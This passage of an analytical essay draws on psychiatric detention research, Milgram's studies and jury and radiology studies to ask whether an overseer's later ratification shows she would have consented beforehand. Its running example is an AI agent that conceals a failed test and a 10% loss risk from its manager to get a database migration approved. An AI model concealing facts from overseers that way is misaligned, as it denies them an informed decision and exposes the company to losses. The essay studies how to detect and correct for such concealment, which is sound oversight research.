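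Differences in age, diagnosis and symptoms did not explain the variation between countries. The researchers wondered whether better legal protection made patients more accepting, since Germany's law included all seven safeguards they listed and England's included only one. They called this speculative because much else differed between the countries, including how staff treated patients and perhaps how readily people give high scores.

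Most of the people entitled to take part are missing from these percentages. Of 4,651 eligible patients, 728 left hospital before anyone could approach them, 771 were too ill, and 826 refused. That left 2,326, of whom 1,497 answered the question at three months. If 63% of those thought the admission was right, that is about 943 people. The true figure for all eligible patients would be 20% if everyone else disapproved and 88% if everyone else approved. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the range is far wider than in the scan studies, where nearly every family answered.

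The researchers found that the people they reached were similar to those they lost on the characteristics they could compare, such as age and diagnosis. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person's opinion of his admission might well affect his willingness to talk to a researcher about it, and hospital records don't contain that opinion. *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009) shows why losing the sickest patients could matter. Most patients who regained the ability to make decisions approved of their treatment in retrospect, and they were more likely to approve than those who did not regain it.

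Patients' approval of being detained may not keep growing with time. In 20 English hospitals outside the European study, 45% of detained patients thought their admission was right after one month and 50% after three months. In a closely related English sample, 40% thought theirs was justified a year after admission. But only 396 of the 1,570 eligible patients answered at one year, so we can't tell whether people had changed their minds or different people were answering.

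What happened after admission also influenced whether patients later approved of it. In the English study, each extra point of satisfaction with treatment during the first week, on a scale of 0 to 10, raised the odds of later approval by 27%. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that, across ten European countries, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6% of the rest. Patients were meant to judge the decision to admit them, but their answers probably also reflect how the hospital treated them afterwards.

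### Milgram's subjects

In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, 84% of respondents said they were glad to have taken part. Only about 1% regretted it, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. Milgram could not have asked his subjects beforehand whether they would agree to be deceived about the shocks, because asking would have revealed the deception.

Baumrind (1964) had already raised a different objection in *Some thoughts on ethics of research*. She argued that subjects have a right to expect the psychologist to care about their welfare, and that psychologists do not always treat them with the respect they deserve. She thought it wrong to put people through so much stress and humiliation, and their being glad afterwards doesn't answer that objection.

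Milgram replied that his results had upset people more than his methods had. He suggested that nobody would have complained if every subject had stopped at the first sign of the learner's discomfort, in effect accusing his critics of outcome bias. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the first sessions, when he could not have known how subjects would react, but much less so for the later ones, which he ran after seeing subjects become distressed.

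A subject's approval also can't count until he knows what was concealed. In the standard account, repeated in a course text on the online learning site Alison, Milgram told subjects the truth immediately and arranged a friendly meeting with the supposed victim. Gina Perry, an Australian journalist who later studied Milgram's archive and interviewed former subjects, disputes this. She argues that many people left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake, and found out only from a report mailed months later. If she is right, some of the gladness subjects reported on the questionnaires may have been relief at not having hurt anyone.

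Not every subject believed the deception. Perry (2019) describes research that found everything from complete belief to scepticism in the subjects' written comments. A man who suspected that the shocks were fake had little to forgive, so his being glad to have taken part is not evidence of how a deceived person would respond. The 84% figure combines answers like his with those of people who thought they had injured a stranger, and it leaves out anyone who didn't return the form.

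### Letting people take their data back

The American Psychological Association's ethics code now allows deception in research only when the study's likely value justifies it and no nondeceptive alternative is feasible (Standard 8.07, reproduced in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*). Psychologists may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as feasible, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

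Letting people withdraw their data afterwards gives them back some control without asking whether they would have agreed beforehand or are glad they took part. But it also produces little evidence about either question, because someone who leaves her data in the study may approve of it, may not care, or may be in a hurry to leave.

The code is stricter about recordings than about data. Under standard 8.03, quoted in LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics*, a psychologist who has used deception can get consent during the debriefing to use a recording of someone's voice or image. If the person says nothing, the psychologist can't use the recording, but can still use the person's data. If a company's agent obtains something by deception and the company can still give it up, it would be sensible for the company to require explicit consent before keeping it.

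Withdrawals can bias results in the same way as refusals in a trial. Suppose 60 of 100 subjects obey an experimenter's cruel instructions, and 20 of those 60 are ashamed and withdraw their data. If nobody else withdraws, the measured obedience rate falls from 60% to 50%.

### What carries over to overseers

Patients and research subjects were judging what others had done to them, which for a detained patient meant his own body and freedom. The manager supervises an agent and is judging an action she was responsible for approving on her company's behalf, so she may be protecting her reputation, and other people may bear the losses. The percentages from hospitals and laboratories are therefore not estimates of how many overseers would ratify an agent's action.

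The emergency trials also differ from the migration because an ethics committee had approved the procedure in advance, knowing what the researchers planned to do and why they could not ask first. Independent reviewers had rejected the worst proposals before any family heard about a trial, which may be one reason so few families refused. Nobody had reviewed the migration agent's plan in this way. A company that cites high rates of deferred consent to defend its agents would be relying on results that may partly depend on a safeguard it doesn't have.

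Missing answers are a problem in any setting. If an agent deceives 100 overseers, and 48 of the 60 who reply ratify, the company might report an 80% approval rate, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The company should not assume that the other 40 would have answered like their colleagues, because some may have left after a migration went wrong, and others may be ignoring a form they find insulting. It should publish the number who did not answer and try to find them.

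The company also needs to be careful about what happens between the act and asking for approval, because it can affect the answer. Detained patients who were satisfied with their first week of treatment were more likely to approve of their admission. A manager may likewise approve of what the company did because it handled her complaint well. That is a good reason for her to trust the company, but it doesn't show whether she would have accepted a 10% risk beforehand.

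Because its overseers are conscious and available beforehand, a company can also ask them what risks they would accept, which emergency researchers cannot do with their patients. At the start of the year, it could ask each manager what risk of a $500,000 loss she would accept to avoid a $30,000 postponement. If she says 3% in January but says in June, after a successful migration, that she would have approved a 10% risk, the company has a reason to doubt her later answer. Her circumstances may have changed, so it should ask her why before recording her ratification as false.

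## Checking ratification against judges who do not know the outcome

A company can check a manager's later approval by comparing it with what she said in January. It can also treat the approval as the result of an imperfect test. A doctor who knows how often a medical test gives false positives and false negatives can still learn from its result. With ratification, the errors are false ratification and false repudiation, and how often each happens probably depends on how the act turned out.

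### The same yes after a success and after a failure

Suppose an agent used concealment to get some acts past its overseers, who would have approved half of them if fully informed. After a good outcome, the overseers ratify 90% of the acts they would have approved and 60% of those they would have refused. After a bad outcome, the rates fall to 50% and 10%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the errors follows the research on outcome bias.

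Bayes' rule gives the probability that an overseer who ratifies after a success would also have approved beforehand:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

The same calculation for the other three cases gives these results:

| Chance of informed prior approval | If she ratifies | If she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | 60% | 20% |
| **Bad outcome** | 83% | 36% |

As with the earlier figures, the company learns more from an answer that goes against the outcome. After a success, someone who would have approved is only 1.5 times as likely to say yes as someone who would have refused (0.9 / 0.6), but after a failure they are five times as likely (0.5 / 0.1). Someone who would have refused is four times as likely to say no as someone who would have approved after a success, but only 1.8 times as likely after a failure.

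The 83% also depends on the assumption that overseers would have approved half of the failed acts. They would probably have approved fewer, because people tend to refuse riskier requests. If the acts they would have refused fail 10% of the time and the others 5%, only a third of the failures are acts they would have approved, and a yes after a failure raises the probability that they would have approved the act to 71%.

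A company that knew the error rates could also correct an overall approval rate. If *p* is the share of successful acts that overseers would have approved, the share they ratify is 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). So if they ratify 81%, *p* is (0.81 − 0.6) / 0.3, or 70%. But the correction magnifies any sampling error. With answers from 100 overseers, the 81% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.3 increases that to about 26 points, so *p* could be from 44% to 96%.

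In practice no company knows its error rates. To estimate them, it needs answers from people whose judgment the outcome could not have affected.

### Asking people who have not heard the result

An outcome-blind panel is one source of such answers. In the migration case, its members would see everything the manager knew that evening, including the agent's request and the $30,000 cost of postponing. They would also see what the agent concealed, including the 10% risk, but not what happened next. Each would then say whether they would have approved.

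Psychologists had a similar idea for experiments that would not work if the subjects knew the truth. Milgram (1977) called it presumptive consent in *Subject Reaction*. Other people read a description of the experiment, and their answers stand in for the consent the real subjects cannot give.

Mannucci (1977), one of his doctoral students, had tried this in *Potential Subjects View Psychology Experiments*. She gave undergraduates booklets that each described six of ten experiments, and at least 48 students read each description. The students said whether they would take part, and whether they would permit the experiment if they sat on a board representing possible subjects. As a check on the method, she included a description of a Nazi experiment that exposed prisoners to freezing temperatures.

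| Experiment | Would take part | Would permit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Conforming to a group's answers** | 81% | 92% |
| **Milgram's obedience study** | 19% | 56% |
| **Making soldiers think their plane would crash** | 19% | 29% |
| **Nazi freezing experiment** | 1% | 15% |

Of these readers, 19% would have taken part in the obedience study, whereas 84% of the subjects who answered Milgram's questionnaire were glad to have done so. Another 27% of readers were unsure, but even if all of them had agreed, the total would be 46%. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how many of Milgram's subjects would have refused if fully informed, but it does suggest that their being glad afterward is a poor guide to whether they would have.

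Mannucci points out that people often fear an experience more than they dislike it when it comes, so the readers may have expected the study to be worse than it was. That would be a flaw in a forecast of how subjects will feel, but it matters less for the hypothetical test, because someone who would have refused out of exaggerated fear would still have refused. A more serious problem is that some readers may have misunderstood the question. Of the 26 who would not take part in the obedience study, 15 said they did not want to give shocks or hurt anyone. Some of them may have thought that agreeing to take part meant agreeing to obey.

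The panel's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In all ten experiments, more people would permit the study than would join it. A company would therefore probably get more approvals by asking its panel whether a manager should be allowed to run the migration than by asking, "Would you approve this if you had to answer for the loss?" The second question puts panel members closer to the manager's position.

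Fourteen of the 96 people who read about the Nazi experiment would have permitted it, and some justified this by saying that the subjects had volunteered, which was false. A company should check that panel members have understood the case before counting their answers.

It must also decide how many approvals are enough. Mannucci discusses Baumrind's suggestion that researchers abandon a study if more than 5% of such a panel question the procedure. She says that none of her ten experiments, including a harmless game, could go ahead by that standard. If a majority were enough, six would pass on the question about permission but only three on the question about taking part. She thought no such cut-off could settle whether a study was ethical. The hypothetical test is narrower because it concerns only whether the manager would have approved, and the company does not need a cut-off for that. If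 6 of 20 panel members would approve, it can start from a probability of about 30% that she would have approved, and then look for evidence about her in particular.

### Varying the result that people see

A company can measure how knowing the outcome affects approval by giving every panel member the same case and varying only the ending. It could tell a randomly chosen third of the panel that the migration succeeded, tell another third that it failed, and tell the rest nothing about the result. If 75% of the first group, 35% of the second and 50% of the third approve, knowing about the success raised approval by 25 percentage points and knowing about the failure lowered it by 15. The study of the heart operation had no group that was told nothing about the result. The company can avoid deceiving anyone by presenting the endings as hypothetical.

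Mannucci tried this with two of her experiments, showing some readers the real results, some false results and some no results. In the false version of the obedience study, fewer than 1% of the subjects obeyed. She made 44 comparisons, and none showed a significant difference between readers of the real and the false results. People who had read either result rated the obedience study as more harmful than did people who had read none, but with so many comparisons this may have been chance.

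This is only weak evidence that outcomes don't matter. With about 48 people in each group, a difference in the share who would permit the study had to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The results also described how the subjects behaved but included nothing about lasting harm. A reader could reasonably think high obedience made the experiment more valuable, more disturbing, or both. Mannucci thought the results had not stood out enough from the descriptions, and she did not rule out that they could affect people's reactions.

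### Radiologists and juries

Doctors accused of missing something on a scan face reviewers who know that the patient came to harm. In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) tested whether radiologists who knew nothing about a lawsuit or the patient's fate would see what the expert witnesses had called critical. They sent out images from six CT studies. According to HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions*, 31 radiologists disagreed with the paid experts.

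Knowing the outcome may have influenced the experts, but they also knew there was a lawsuit and were paid for their opinions. The study does not show which of these mattered, and the disagreement concerned a single lawsuit. Still, the radiologists read several scans, which made it harder to guess which one had led to the lawsuit. A company could do the same by mixing the migration with ordinary requests. If it convened a panel only when something had gone wrong, the members would soon realize that the outcome was bad.

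Some courts hide part of the outcome from juries by splitting the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant is liable before they hear evidence about the plaintiff's injuries. In an ordinary civil trial, jurors hear about the defendant's conduct and the injuries together. The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, reports the common criticism that this evidence of injuries helps the plaintiff win on liability.

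USLAW's *Issue Bifurcation Avoiding Confusion and Improving Outcomes* cites a 1966 study in which plaintiffs won 66% of ordinary trials but only 44% of split ones. The article supports split trials and argues that they do not deserve their reputation for favouring defendants. If the courts did not assign cases to the two kinds of trial at random, the cases may have differed in other ways. Even if hearing about injuries later caused the whole 22-point gap, the split juries were not necessarily right more often, because the harm can be evidence about conduct. A badly crushed car, for example, may show how fast the other driver was going.

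The hypothetical test avoids that difficulty because damage nobody knew about on the evening of the request could not have affected the manager's decision.

### Asking earlier, from a list written in advance

The company doesn't need a panel if it can ask the manager before she learns the result. It can do this even after the migration has finished, as long as nobody has checked whether the records are intact. The company could keep the result of that check from her for a day while someone else tells her what the agent hid. She would still know about the lie, and it might be too late to postpone, but the result could not influence her. This would only work for concealments that are discovered quickly.

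It is better still if the manager has the facts before she approves anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested people reviewing AI agents' requests. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving them the relevant evidence. Adding a summary of what the action would lead to was associated with a further fall, though the size of that effect was very uncertain. Reviewers without the evidence approved actions that others refused when they had it, so it would be unsafe to assume that a deceived manager would have said yes anyway. People with the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those with only the log, so more disclosure can produce some mistaken refusals.

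Whenever the company asks, it should already have a written list of what the disclosure must contain. The list might require every failed test, every known chance of losing more than $10,000, every irreversible step, and every outside group the action could harm. Hindsight about which facts mattered cannot influence a list the company wrote in January, before anyone requested the migration.

No list will cover everything relevant that an agent might know, such as that the only engineer who understands the old database is about to resign. The company could add a general requirement to disclose anything else that might have changed the decision, and let someone who does not know the outcome decide what falls under it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also recommends linking each claim in a summary to evidence that reviewers can inspect, and marking gaps in the record.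 It proposes giving reviewers deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they notice. A company could test its own panels this way, but neither a panel nor a list can recover a fact missing from every record.

### The panel is not the manager

A panel can show what people like the manager would have approved, but the hypothetical test depends on what she herself would have approved, and people disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled the risk of 125 actions by AI agents. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were only two labels and reviewers used each equally often, two reviewers would agree about 76% of the time, so using one's label to predict the other's would give the wrong answer about 24% of the time.

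How much this matters depends on the panel's answers. If 19 of 20 members would refuse the migration, the manager probably would have refused it too, unless she had unusual preferences or knew something they did not. If 11 would refuse and 9 approve, the panel is almost no help in working out what she would have done.

Whether the company should rely on the panel also depends on what it wants to know. It can reasonably rely on the panel to decide whether agents should take a 10% risk of this kind without asking, because it is setting a policy for many managers. But if it is deciding whether the agent had this manager's authority, the panel's majority cannot replace her, because a cautious manager had the right to refuse a risk that most of her colleagues would have taken.

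The manager's earlier decisions can help the company estimate whether she would have approved the request. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of managers are bold and approve 90% of requests like this one, while 40% are cautious and approve 15%. About 60% of a large panel would approve. If this manager refused one similar request in the past, she is probably cautious, and the chance that she would have approved this one falls to about 26%. If she refused three, it falls to about 15%. With a record like that, the company should trust her history over the panel.

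The earlier decisions count only if she knew the facts when she made them. If the same agent prepared the earlier requests, it may have hidden failed tests from her then too, in which case a long record of approvals would show only that it had deceived her before. The company should use requests that someone has checked against the logs. It should also compare the stakes, since a manager who accepted a 10% chance of losing $5,000 may not accept the same chance of losing $500,000.

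If neither the panel nor her past decisions clearly show what she would have decided, the company should record that it does not know.

### An experiment to measure the errors

Researchers could settle much of the factual dispute by giving many overseers the same request and randomly varying when they learn the truth. The overseers would run a simulated company and approve an agent's requests, with real bonuses depending on the results. An honest agent would tell one group about the failed backup test before they decided. In the other groups, the agent would hide it and someone would disclose it later, either before the result was known, after a success, or after a failure.

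With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| When the overseer learns about the failed test | Share who approve |
|---|---|
| **Before the act, from an honest agent** | 50% |
| **After the act, with the result unknown** | 40% |
| **After a success** | 75% |
| **After a failure** | 30% |

The first group shows what informed overseers decide beforehand. The drop to 40% would show the combined effect of the lie and of asking after the act. Comparing the 40% with the last two figures would show the effect of knowing the outcome. Without the second group, researchers might mistake anger at the lie for a reaction to the outcome.

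They would need to run all four groups twice, once with an easily reversible migration and once with an irreversible one. Even the honest request needs both versions, because an irreversible migration is riskier and informed overseers may refuse it more often. Comparing later approval of irreversible acts with prior approval of reversible ones would mix up the effect of timing with the effect of reversibility. As in any review of this kind, the overseers should say separately whether they would have approved, whether the result should stand and whether they have a complaint.

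About 60 people in each group would be enough for a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 75%. Detecting a difference of 50% versus 40% would take nearly 400 per group, or about 3,100 people across the eight groups.

Even a large experiment of this kind could not show how often overseers ratify acts they would have rejected beforehand. If 50% approve beforehand and 75% ratify after a success, the overseers may be ratifying 90% of the acts they would have approved and 60% of the others, as in the first example. A ratified act would then have a 60% chance of being one they would have approved. But rates of 100% and 50% would produce the same total and raise that chance to 67%, while rates of 80% and 70% would lower it to 53%. Equal approval rates before and after would not prove that ratification is accurate either, because false ratifications and false repudiations could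 cancel out.

Using requests with different levels of risk would help researchers estimate how often overseers ratify actions they would have refused. Suppose that informed overseers approve 80% of low-risk requests and 20% of high-risk ones, and that after a success they ratify 84% and 66%. If success affects their judgment equally at both levels of risk, they must ratify 90% of the requests they would have approved and 60% of those they would have refused. The effect may not be equal, since people might forgive a small gamble more readily than a large one. Researchers could check this by adding a third level of risk.

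A limited search found no study like this with AI agents, with either human or AI overseers. The closest is *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which compared how well AI models corrected an agent's mistakes before and after the result was known. The agents handled refunds, cancellations and stock for a simulated online shop. In one part of the study, a model saw a whole run, knew it had failed, and proposed one replacement action. In the other, it watched a run step by step without knowing how it would end, and could replace one irreversible action before the agent took it. The researchers then restored the shop to its exact earlier state, made the change and let the agent continue.

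GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing runs after they had failed, but the weakest of the five that supervised runs live. On the same runs, it did 14.5 percentage points worse as a live supervisor than when repairing them afterward. Skill at explaining a failure therefore does not guarantee good judgment before one. Knowing the outcome may not fully explain the gap, because the live supervisors could intervene only just before an irreversible action, while the models looking back could choose any step. The agents made honest mistakes and concealed nothing, and nobody asked the supervisors to ratify what had happened.

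Researchers could adapt the method by having the agent hide a fact, disclose it to the supervisor before or after the result, and ask whether the supervisor would have approved. Unlike a person, an AI supervisor does not remember its earlier answer in a fresh session, so researchers could give the same model the same case many times under each condition and estimate how often it ratifies what it would otherwise have refused. They would still have to test people separately, since a model's error rates may be very different from a manager's.
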